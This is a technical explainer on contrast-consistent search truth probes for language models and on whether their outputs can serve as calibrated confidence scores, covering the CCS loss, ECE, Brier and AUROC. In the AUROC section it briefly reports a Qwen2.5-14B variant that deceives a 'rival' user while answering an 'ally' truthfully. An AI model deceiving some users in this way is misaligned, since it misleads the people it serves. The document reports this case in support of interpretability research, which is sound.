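# Calibrating truth probes trained without labels: can contrast-consistent search give usable confidence scores?

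## Truth probes without labels, and how a confidence score is judged

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a number meant to show whether a statement is true. Most truth probes learn from examples that people have labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and relies instead on the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A CCS probe outputs a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability.

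Even if the probe is mostly right, that number may not be usable as a confidence score. Someone who sees 0.9 next to an answer will assume that about nine in ten such answers are correct. In *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a 2023 Stanford student project, Tao, McCann and Calero Forero wanted to show a CCS probability beside every output of a language model so that the user could judge how far to trust it. Judging how close CCS comes to that requires knowing how the method produces its number and which measures to grade the number by.

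### Hidden states, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state or activation, with hundreds or thousands of entries. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while keeping the language model fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, then their hidden states are separated along some direction.

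The usual way to find such a direction is to fit a logistic regression to labelled statements. This works when people know the answers, but less well when they cannot check them or when the labels contain human mistakes. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) count it as an advantage of CCS that it does not assume the model's truth values agree with human labels.

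CCS replaces labels with contrast pairs, each made by completing one question with two opposite answers. For example, the question "Are cats mammals?" gives the texts "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true, and CCS can use that fact without a label identifying the true one. Other opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review that reads "I loved this movie". Somebody still has to write questions with two clear-cut, mutually exclusive answers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this dependence on carefully built data as a remaining limit of CCS.

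### The procedure

Contrast-consistent search starts with $n$ questions $q_1, \dots, q_n$. For each question $q_i$, it runs a "Yes" text $x_i^+$ and a "No" text $x_i^-$ through the language model and keeps the hidden state of the last token of each, written $\phi(x_i^+)$ and $\phi(x_i^-)$.

The two vectors differ in at least two respects. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No"; and one text is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest, but the first is much easier to find. A classifier that returned 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No" would never contradict itself and would never hesitate, and it would know nothing about cats. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the mean of each group from its members:

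$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Here $\mu^+$ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ is the average over all the "No" texts. After the subtraction, the two groups share a centre and no longer form separate clusters.

Next comes the probe, a linear map followed by the sigmoid:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

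The weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ are all that CCS trains. It chooses them to make two quantities small. The consistency loss penalises a pair whose two probabilities do not sum to one:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\,\right]^2$$

The confidence loss penalises a pair whose smaller probability is far from zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

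The total loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs. Both are needed because a probe could get a consistency loss of zero by always returning 0.5, or a confidence loss of zero by always returning 0. Burns and colleagues train from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest final loss, so choosing among runs uses no labels either.

After training, $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$ should both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". They rarely agree exactly, because the loss only encourages consistency, so the method takes their average as the raw score:

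$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x_i^+) + (1 - p(x_i^-))\right)$$

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss for this pair is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the raw score is 0.85. Since 0.85 exceeds 0.5, the probe's answer is "Yes".

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes CCS geometrically, as a search for a plane through the space of hidden states that passes between the two members of every pair, at an equal distance from both. Many planes nearly meet this condition by chance. For example, along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary, every probability is near 0.5, so every pair sums to nearly one, whatever the statements are about.

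Schouten and Bloem argue that the confidence loss helps mostly by steering the probe away from such directions. In their tests on statements about which country a city lies in, full CCS reached 99% accuracy, the confidence loss alone 98%, and the consistency loss alone 70%. The consistency loss alone still did badly when they blocked the trivial 0.5 solution by other means. So besides ruling out the trivial solution, the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions of high variance, and in a well-built set of contrast pairs truth is often one of those.

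### Which end means "true"

The loss does not determine whether a high score means "Yes" or "No". Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $b$ changes every $p(x)$ to $1 - p(x)$. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 is then scored 0.1 and 0.9, but its loss is still 0.01 because the two probabilities still sum to one and the smaller is still 0.1. Two probes that give opposite answers to every question can therefore fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the random starting point.

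Burns and colleagues score each test set under both readings and publish the better accuracy, and later work has often done the same. This is a reasonable test of whether a direction related to truth exists, but it slightly inflates the accuracy of weak probes because no result can fall below 50%. A probe that guessed at random on 400 test questions would average about 52% under this rule.

The problem is more serious for a confidence score, because a user with one new question has no test set on which to try both readings, and when a reversed probe gives high confidence, it gives it to the wrong answer. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to find the orientation without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides of the probe, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. Where these compound statements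 land shows which side means true. Burns and colleagues say this would work in principle, provided that the language model handles conjunctions. In practice, a handful of labeled questions would normally settle the orientation too.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topic classification, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), story completion, reading questions and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from most datasets, balanced them so that each answer was right half the time, trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no worked examples and takes the answer it assigns the higher probability, and with a logistic regression trained on the true labels. They treated the logistic regression as a ceiling.

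| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS averaged 71.2% across five models, four points above calibrated zero-shot prompting and 12.5 points below the supervised probe. This mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of the gain over prompting comes from T5 and GPT-J, and CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, by 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

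"Calibrated" has a special sense in the name of that baseline. Language models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so Burns and colleagues shifted the decision threshold until half of the predictions fell on each side. This removes a bias in the answers, but it does not ensure that predictions given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, which is what calibration means everywhere else in this subject.

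Burns and colleagues put a string of questions with absurdly wrong answers before the real question to try to get the model to imitate them. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that the hidden states keep information that the output loses. However, they report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, which weakens this evidence because the prefix may have confused the model more than it misled it.

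These models are small by present standards, and the averages hide a lot of variation. Schouten and Bloem reran CCS on Llama-2-7b, a later model from Meta, using nine datasets and 30 random starts for each. With the hidden state of the answer token, accuracy was between 99% and 100% on three sets of simple factual statements, 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on IMDB film reviews. On RTE, an entailment dataset, it averaged 54%, which is close to chance. On SNLI, another entailment dataset, single runs ranged from 49% to 90%. They removed the dependence on the starting point by rewriting the objective as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution. This version matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and on the hard datasets its accuracy fell between those of the best and worst CCS runs. The quality of a CCS probe thus depends heavily on the data.

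### What accuracy leaves open

Researchers often interpret the raw score as a measure of the model's belief. Schouten and colleagues treat it as a language model's "degree of belief" in a sentence, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents it as the model's internal estimate of the truth of a proposition. Burns and colleagues call the probe's output a probability, but they listed "calibrating its probabilities" among the straightforward improvements they left for later work.

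The caution was justified, because accuracy puts almost no constraint on the size of the scores. The raw score exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p(x_i^+)$ is larger than $p(x_i^-)$, and since the sigmoid always rises, that happens exactly when

$$\theta^{\top}\left(\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) - \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-)\right) > 0$$

Multiplying $\theta$ by ten doesn't change the sign of this expression for any question, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same, but the scores change. For example, with $b = 0$, a pair whose sums before the sigmoid are 0.4 and −0.4 has a raw score of 0.60. After the multiplication, the sums are 4 and −4, and the raw score is 0.98. Accuracy depends on the direction of $\theta$, but confidence also depends on its length. The training loss determines this length, but it never compares scores with correct answers, and its form favours extreme scores.

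Schouten and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they compared CCS with other probes. They first had to rescale the probes so that their outputs had equal variance, because the same change in score meant different things for different probing methods.

### Calibration, reliability curves and ECE

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a guide to a widely used machine-learning library, gives the standard reading: among the items that get a score close to 0.8, about 80% should belong to the positive class. In symbols, with $\hat{p}$ for the stated probability,

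$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat{p} = r) = r \quad \text{for every } r \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

There are two ways to apply this to CCS. The raw score is a probability that the answer is "Yes", so one can check it against how often "Yes" is right. One can also convert it into confidence in whichever answer the probe picked, so that a raw score of 0.05 becomes 95% confidence in "No", and check that against how often the probe is right. The second version is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. Most of the measures below can give different results for the two versions.

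Calibration is usually shown with a reliability curve, or reliability diagram, which groups predictions into bins by score, say ten of them, and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average score. A calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. An overconfident one has points below the diagonal at high scores, such as an observed frequency of 0.70 at an average score of 0.95. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), which traces the diagram to work by Murphy and Winkler in 1977, distinguishes bins of equal width from bins with equal numbers of items. The choice matters when scores pile up near 0 and 1, because equal-width bins then leave the middle of the curve almost empty. Sampling noise also affects the curve. With 400 test questions spread evenly over ten bins, the observed frequency in a bin with a true frequency of 70%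 has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\right|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses ECE as its main measure, and adds the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, for applications where one badly wrong range of scores would be dangerous.

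A low ECE doesn't show that a classifier has learned anything. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that random guesses on a balanced test set can reach an ECE of about zero. Such guesses are right half the time, so they are well calibrated if their stated confidence is 50%. ECE is also not the single accepted measure of calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts 82 major metrics, and Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues note in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* that there is no consensus on how to measure distance from perfect calibration, although its definition is agreed.

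### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures how well the scores rank true items above false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of true items scored above a threshold against the share of false items scored above it, as the threshold varies. An AUROC of 1 means that every true item outranks every false one, and 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance.

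AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every score or adding a constant to all of them leaves it unchanged. Reversing the order does change it, and a value near 0 indicates an excellent ranking in reverse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example from outside CCS, using a version of Qwen2.5-14B that answers an "ally" truthfully and deceives a "rival" almost every time. A truth probe fitted on ally conversations and scored on rival ones had an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 40. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 at every layer measured, which shows that the information was still present at layer 40 and the first probe had ranked it in reverse.

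### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

The outcome $o_i$ is 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. On yes-no questions, scoring the probability of "Yes" gives the same result as scoring the confidence in the chosen answer, because switching between them flips both the prediction and the outcome.

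The score rewards two things at once. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Put all items with the same stated probability $f_k$ into one group of size $n_k$, let $\bar{o}_k$ be the observed frequency in that group, and let $\bar{o}$ be the frequency overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1 - \bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

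Reliability, despite its name, is an error. It is zero for a calibrated classifier and grows with miscalibration. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in how often they turn out right, and higher resolution lowers the total. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so changing the scores does not affect it.

If a probe assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 100 answers and 70 of them are right, the squared error is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ for each right answer and $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ for each wrong one. The Brier score is the mean of these errors, 0.2725. Assigning 0.70 to every answer would give a better (lower) score of 0.21. Even assigning 0.5 to every answer, which favors neither right nor wrong, would give a better score of 0.25, because the squared error is $0.5^2$ whether the answer is right or wrong.

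Suppose the 100 answers fall into two groups: 50 easy ones, of which 45 are right, and 50 hard ones, of which 25 are right. A probe that can distinguish the groups can give the easy answers a score of 0.9 and the hard ones 0.5, which is more informative than giving all 100 the same score.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
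| 0.95 for all | 0.2725 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 for all | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 for easy, 0.50 for hard | 0.17 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 for easy, 0.90 for hard | 0.254 | 0.084 | 0.04 | 0.245 | 0.74 |

Uncertainty is 0.21 in every row. The probe ranks the answers the same way in the last two rows, so AUROC and resolution are the same, but the overconfident version has a Brier score above 0.25. Replacing its scores of 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.90 with 0.50 gives the other version. Corrections such as Platt scaling and isotonic regression learn these replacements from labelled data. In the first row the probe gives every answer the same score, so replacing that score can lower the Brier score to 0.21 but no further.

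The split also shows why a lower Brier score is weak evidence of better calibration. A probe that assigned 0.95 to the easy answers and 0.55 to the hard ones would be slightly overconfident in both groups, yet its Brier score would be 0.1725, better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated flat 0.70. The scikit-learn documentation also warns that a lower Brier score can go with worse calibration if the classifier has become better at telling cases apart. Tao and colleagues therefore restrict their Brier comparisons to probes of similar accuracy.

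On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-no questions about short passages, Tao and colleagues measured an average Brier score of 0.2592 for uncorrected CCS with the DeBERTa model. As probabilities, its scores were worse than a constant 0.5, which would have scored 0.25. The probe still answered 65.8% of the questions correctly, so its outputs clearly contained some information about the answers. Assigning a confidence of 0.658 to every answer it gave would have produced a Brier score of about 0.225.

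### What "usable" will mean

A usable confidence score has to be at least roughly calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, within sampling error. It also has to be informative. Scoring every answer 0.70 is perfectly calibrated if 70% of them are right, but it doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Resolution and AUROC measure informativeness, and the Brier score combines it with calibration. How much of each a user needs depends on the purpose. A good ranking is enough for sending the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a human reviewer, but a user who acts on any answer scored above 0.9 needs scores in that range to be calibrated.

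Both properties also have to hold on new data, meaning questions that were not used to train the probe or fit a correction, and preferably questions of another kind. CCS is appealing because it needs no labels, but evaluating its scores requires them, because every measure above, including ECE and the Brier score, compares scores with known outcomes. When labels are available, a supervised probe usually is too, and it was more accurate than CCS in the results of Burns and colleagues. A user without labels has to rely on calibration measured on other questions.

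## Why the probe's output is not yet a probability

Logistic regression's scores roughly match its accuracy because every confident mistake raises its training loss. CCS trains without labels that mark answers as mistakes, so its loss can't penalize confident mistakes in the same way. The formula for the CCS loss explains most of what determines the size of its scores, without any experiment.

### Consistency leaves the scale open

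Let $z = \theta^{\top}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b$ be the number that the probe computes before the sigmoid. In an exactly consistent pair, the "Yes" text has some value $z$ and the "No" text has $-z$. Multiplying both by a positive number $k$ keeps the pair consistent, because

$$\sigma(kz) + \sigma(-kz) = 1 \quad \text{for every } k$$

The tenfold increase in the weights that took a score from 0.60 to 0.98 therefore leaves the consistency loss at zero. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one, but scores can follow this rule without being calibrated. For example, someone who forecasts a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of a dry day every morning, regardless of the conditions, follows it too.

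Schouten and colleagues list the length of the weight vector, $\|\mathbf{w}\| = c$, as a separate condition for an ideal CCS solution. None of the other conditions determines $c$.

An experiment by Schouten and Bloem shows that the accuracy of CCS depends little on the length of its weight vector. They set this length to one and also removed the directions in which the training data do not vary. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original on all five datasets they tried, for example at 87% on the IMDB film reviews.

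### The loss is lowest at certainty

That leaves the confidence loss to set the scale. In a consistent pair $p(x_i^-) = 1 - p(x_i^+)$, so the consistency loss is zero. Writing $p$ for $p(x_i^+)$, the whole loss is then

$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \min\{p,\; 1-p\}^2$$

This is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends.

Suppose that "Yes" is the right answer to 70% of the questions with a certain kind of hidden state. A calibrated probe would score them 0.7. The Brier score would reward it for doing so, because its expected value when the true frequency is $q$ is

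$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The CCS loss does not contain $q$ at all.

| Score given to "Yes" | CCS loss | Expected Brier score if "Yes" is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

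If the correct score is 0.7, the CCS loss is lower for a score of 0.9 than for 0.7, and a score of 0, which is confident in the less likely answer, does as well as a score of 1. Tao and colleagues object to the confidence term in this loss because it penalises intermediate scores, which a probe should give when the evidence is weak.

Burns and colleagues justify the term by interpreting it as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. But a probability describes how far the evidence settles whether a statement is true, which the law does not address. For example, a 70% chance of rain tomorrow is consistent with the fact that it will either rain or stay dry.

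A better loss could make the scores less extreme, but it could not guarantee calibration without labels. If two datasets had identical hidden states but different right answers, any training procedure without labels would produce the same probe and scores from both, and those scores could not be calibrated on both.

### What holds the scores back

If every pair were consistent, training would push all scores towards 0 and 1. In practice, the same weights apply to every pair, and some pairs have both members on the same side of the probe's decision boundary. If $\theta$ and $b$ are multiplied by a growing factor $k$, with the probe's direction fixed, the loss of each pair approaches a limit that depends only on the signs of its two $z$ values.

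| Signs of the two $z$ values | Scores approach | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both positive | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both negative | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss for a pair with opposite signs falls to zero even if the false text has the higher score, because swapping the two scores changes neither term of the loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves more generally that, for any probe and any choice of questions, some function of the texts has the same loss but gives the opposite answers to exactly those questions.

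So same-sign pairs, rather than wrong answers, limit the scale. In logistic regression, by contrast, the loss on a misclassified item rises without limit as $k$ grows, and a few such items are enough to stop the weights from growing.

A made-up dataset illustrates the size of the effect. The opposite-sign pairs have $z$ values of 1 and −1. Half of the same-sign pairs have values of 1 and 0.5, and the other half have −1 and −0.5. For each share of same-sign pairs, one value of $k$ minimizes the average CCS loss.

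| Share of same-sign pairs | Best $k$ | Confidence in the answer for the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 1.3 | 0.79 |
| 10% | about 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 2% | about 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 0% | no limit | approaches 1 |

This calculation does not depend on the probe's accuracy. If 2% of pairs are same-sign, the confidence is 0.95 whether the probe gets 60% or 99% of the other pairs right.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, describe the same limit in terms of displacements and midpoints. The displacement of a pair is the difference between its two hidden states, and the midpoint lies halfway between them. If the midpoints are spread much more widely along the probe's direction than the displacements, both members of many pairs end up on the same flat end of the sigmoid. CCS therefore has to balance separating the members of each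 pair against keeping the midpoints close together. When they tuned a simpler loss to imitate CCS, using explicit weights for these two goals, the best match put at least 0.9 on keeping the midpoints together and at most 0.1 on separating the pairs, so avoiding same-sign pairs strongly affected where the probe ended up in their tests.

When same-sign pairs are rare, the loss keeps falling slowly as the weights grow, so their final scale also depends on when training stops. Fry and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.01. Burns and colleagues used the same learning rate with AdamW, an optimiser that can also shrink the weights a little at each step. Neither group chose these settings to make an output of 0.8 correspond to an 80% chance of being true.

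The limits of 2 and 1 for the two kinds of same-sign pair also differ, which makes the loss lopsided. The confidence loss rewards scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. A probe that gave every text the same score $s$ would have a loss of $(2s-1)^2 + s^2$, which is lowest at 0.4, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* points out. Its remedy is a symmetric confidence loss, which takes the smallest of the two scores and their two complements:

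$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{\,p(x_i^+),\; p(x_i^-),\; 1-p(x_i^+),\; 1-p(x_i^-)\,\}^2$$

Both kinds of same-sign pair then approach a loss of 1, and a constant probe has the same loss at 0.4 and 0.6. This removes the downward lean, but the loss for a consistent pair is still lowest at certainty. The lean matters less for the raw score, which adds $p(x_i^+)$ and subtracts $p(x_i^-)$, so an equal shift in both cancels out. It matters more when someone scores a single statement without its negation.

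### One score for different situations

The average in the raw score has a cost of its own. It can be written as

$$\tilde{p}(q_i) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p(x_i^+) - p(x_i^-)\right)$$

so it depends only on the difference between the two scores. If "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" both score 0.5, the raw score is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if both score 0.98. In the former case neither text lies clearly on either side of the probe. In the latter the probe rates two contradictory statements as almost certainly true, which suggests that it is responding to something the two texts have in common. The CCS losses of the two pairs are far apart, at 0.25 and 1.88, and a user could tell the pairs apart from the sum of the two scores, but the raw score throws that sum away.

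In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or invented content in a model's output), a score of 0.5 can have a third meaning, which is that there is no working probe. Its implementation of CCS uses the raw score as the hallucination score, uses labels only to decide which end means "hallucinated", and returns 0.5 if the probe's training fails.

Same-sign pairs also make the ranking of questions depend on the scale. Suppose one question's texts have $z$ values of 3 and 1, and another's have 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying all values by 0.2 gives raw scores of 0.55 and 0.52, so the first question ranks higher. Multiplying them by 5 instead gives 0.50 and 0.92, so the second ranks higher. Both answers are "Yes" at either scale, so accuracy does not change, but AUROC can. A correction that uses only the raw score cannot recover the earlier order, because it does not use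 the two values behind each score.

### Confidence and accuracy in UnifiedQA

CCS scores may still be well calibrated in practice. If a language model represents hard questions less distinctly than easy ones, the representations of a hard question's two texts will be closer together and the raw score will be nearer to 0.5. Confidence would then correlate with accuracy to some extent, although the loss does not require this.

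Fry and colleagues found a case in which the more confident probe was less accurate. They studied UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that processes the input text and a decoder that generates the answer. They trained CCS probes on the last hidden state of each, using 600 BoolQ questions for training and 400 for testing. Histograms of the scores showed that the encoder probe was much more confident, but it was right on 52.3% of the questions. The decoder probe was right on 97.8%, although its scores clustered around 0.5.

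| UnifiedQA on BoolQ | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| CCS scores | more confident | clustered around 0.5 |
| Accuracy of CCS | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of a supervised probe | 88.8% | 98.5% |
| Average similarity between CCS directions from different starts | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Average similarity of CCS directions to the supervised direction | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The similarities in the table are cosine similarities, which are 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles.

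On 400 questions, guessing would be right about 52% of the time on average when the better of the two readings counts, so the encoder probe was no better than chance. It was also heavily overconfident, while the decoder probe was heavily underconfident, so no fixed adjustment could correct both. Pulling every CCS score towards 0.5 would reduce the encoder probe's overconfidence but make the decoder probe even more underconfident.

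The encoder did contain the information, since a supervised probe reached 88.8% on it. CCS found a different direction, and roughly the same one from most starting points. On RTE, the entailment dataset, the encoder probes agreed even more closely, with an average similarity of 0.97, but their accuracy was 51.8%. These results don't support treating agreement between training runs as a sign that the probe has found the truth, as a user without labels might do.

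A low training loss is not a reliable guide either. Burns and colleagues used UnifiedQA's encoder because its unsupervised loss was generally lower than the decoder's. The choice made little difference in their tests, where accuracy was 82.1% with the encoder and 81.0% with the decoder. But when Fry and colleagues tested both on five datasets, the encoder averaged 68.6% and the decoder 83.1%. Extreme scores are one way to get a low loss, so choosing by loss tends to favour confident probes, including those that track something other than truth.

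The histograms show that a more confident CCS probe is not necessarily more accurate, but they cover only one model and one dataset, which is too little to tell how often CCS goes this wrong.

### The shape of the scores follows the loss

Tao and colleagues compared three versions of the training loss on the DeBERTa model, sorting the test scores into ten bins for each. With the original loss, most scores fell near 0 or 1. Without the confidence loss, the scores gathered around 0.5. Raising the confidence loss to the sixth power gave a distribution between these two.

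The sixth power works by weakening the term, because the smaller score of a pair lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when raised to a higher power. Raising the exponent from two to six cuts the penalty at a score of 0.5 from 0.25 to about 0.016. At a score of 0.1, the slope, which determines how hard training pushes the score, drops from 0.2 to 0.00006, so a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 is under almost no pressure to become more extreme.

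The resulting spread of scores does not show that the probe is calibrated. For a consistent pair, the weakened loss is still lowest at 0 and 1, and it still does not use the right answers. A different exponent would give a different spread for the same questions. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024), which builds a related probe, makes the exponent a setting to tune.

The harm done by extreme scores depends on how often the probe is right. In Tao and colleagues' tests on BoolQ, CCS had an accuracy of 65.8% and a worse Brier score than a constant 0.5. A probe with the same accuracy would match CCS's Brier score by giving every answer a confidence of about 0.84. On IMDB, CCS had an accuracy of 86.1% and a Brier score of 0.107. A constant confidence of 0.861 would have scored 0.120, so the size of CCS's scores on these film reviews carried some information about which answers were right.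 The same form of training loss suited IMDB much better than BoolQ.

### Confidence as a measure of variance

The probe needs the confidence loss for accuracy, although the histograms might suggest leaving it out. Schouten and Bloem found the same pattern in reviews as in statements about cities. On IMDB, full CCS averaged 87% over 30 random starts, the confidence loss alone 81% and the consistency loss alone 60%. On Amazon reviews, the confidence loss alone did as well as the full method, with 94% against 93%, while the consistency loss alone reached 67%. The confidence loss alone was less dependable on IMDB, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of nine points between starts, while that of the full method hardly varied.

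Their explanation also depends on the size of $z$. The confidence loss reaches zero only if one text of each pair has a score of exactly 0 or 1, which the sigmoid outputs only when $z$ is infinite. Minimising this loss therefore means making the $z$ values large. When the weights have a fixed length, training does this by turning the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot.

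They checked this by comparing the probes with the principal components of the hidden states, which are the directions of greatest variance, in descending order. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no weight on the first few components. Adding the confidence loss increased that weight. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component.

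Along a high-variance direction, even a small weight vector produces large $z$ values and hence scores near 0 and 1. A probe can therefore be confident because its feature is prominent in the hidden states, even without strong evidence about the answer. The pull towards high variance helps accuracy when truth is a prominent feature, but it is just as strong towards any other prominent feature.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that the method should look for relative consistency, meaning that the hidden states of the two texts in a pair should nearly cancel along the chosen direction, compared with how much the hidden states vary along it. This is a better target for finding the direction, but it does not set the scale. Doubling the weights doubles both the remainder after cancellation and the variation, so their ratio stays the same. Getting probabilities from such a probe therefore requires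 setting the length of the weight vector by some other means.

### Probability, belief or neither

Fry and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from this, proposing that researchers stop treating CCS output as a probability. They argue that the probe only compares the two statements in a pair. They plotted the hidden states of T5-base, another language model, on BoolQ and found that the boundary where the probe gives 0.5 did not cleanly separate true statements from false ones. A statement scored 0.6 may well be false, even if the probe usually ranks the true statement in a pair above the false one.

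Other researchers still use the language of probability and belief. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (November 2025) treats the score as the model's estimate of truth. It also says in a note that the scores are not probabilities in the classical sense, and describes them as relative magnitudes of activation, which it interprets as beliefs.

One of the paper's own measures shows why the two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Its Contradiction Index compares a safe statement with a harmful counterpart, each completed with "Yes" and "No". The index is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. The paper describes it as the probability that the model agrees with both statements or disagrees with both. That would be a fair description if the two statements were independent and each statement's "Yes" and "No" scores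 summed to one. The scores need not sum to one, so the index runs from 0 to 2. It can still be useful for finding contradictions, but values above 1 cannot be probabilities.

Schouten and colleagues provide better support for the belief reading by testing how the scores respond to evidence. They put premises before a hypothesis and scored it with several probes, including a close variant of CCS that they call contrast-consistent reflection. On grade-school science questions given to Llama-2-7b, this variant, trained on examples with premises, gave the hypotheses an average score of 0.50 with no premise, 0.86 after supporting premises and 0.18 after contradicting ones. In the larger Llama-2-13b, they also moved the premises' hidden states along the probe's direction, and the hypotheses' scores shifted as expected, by about ten percentage points at most. The model therefore seems to use what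 the direction encodes.

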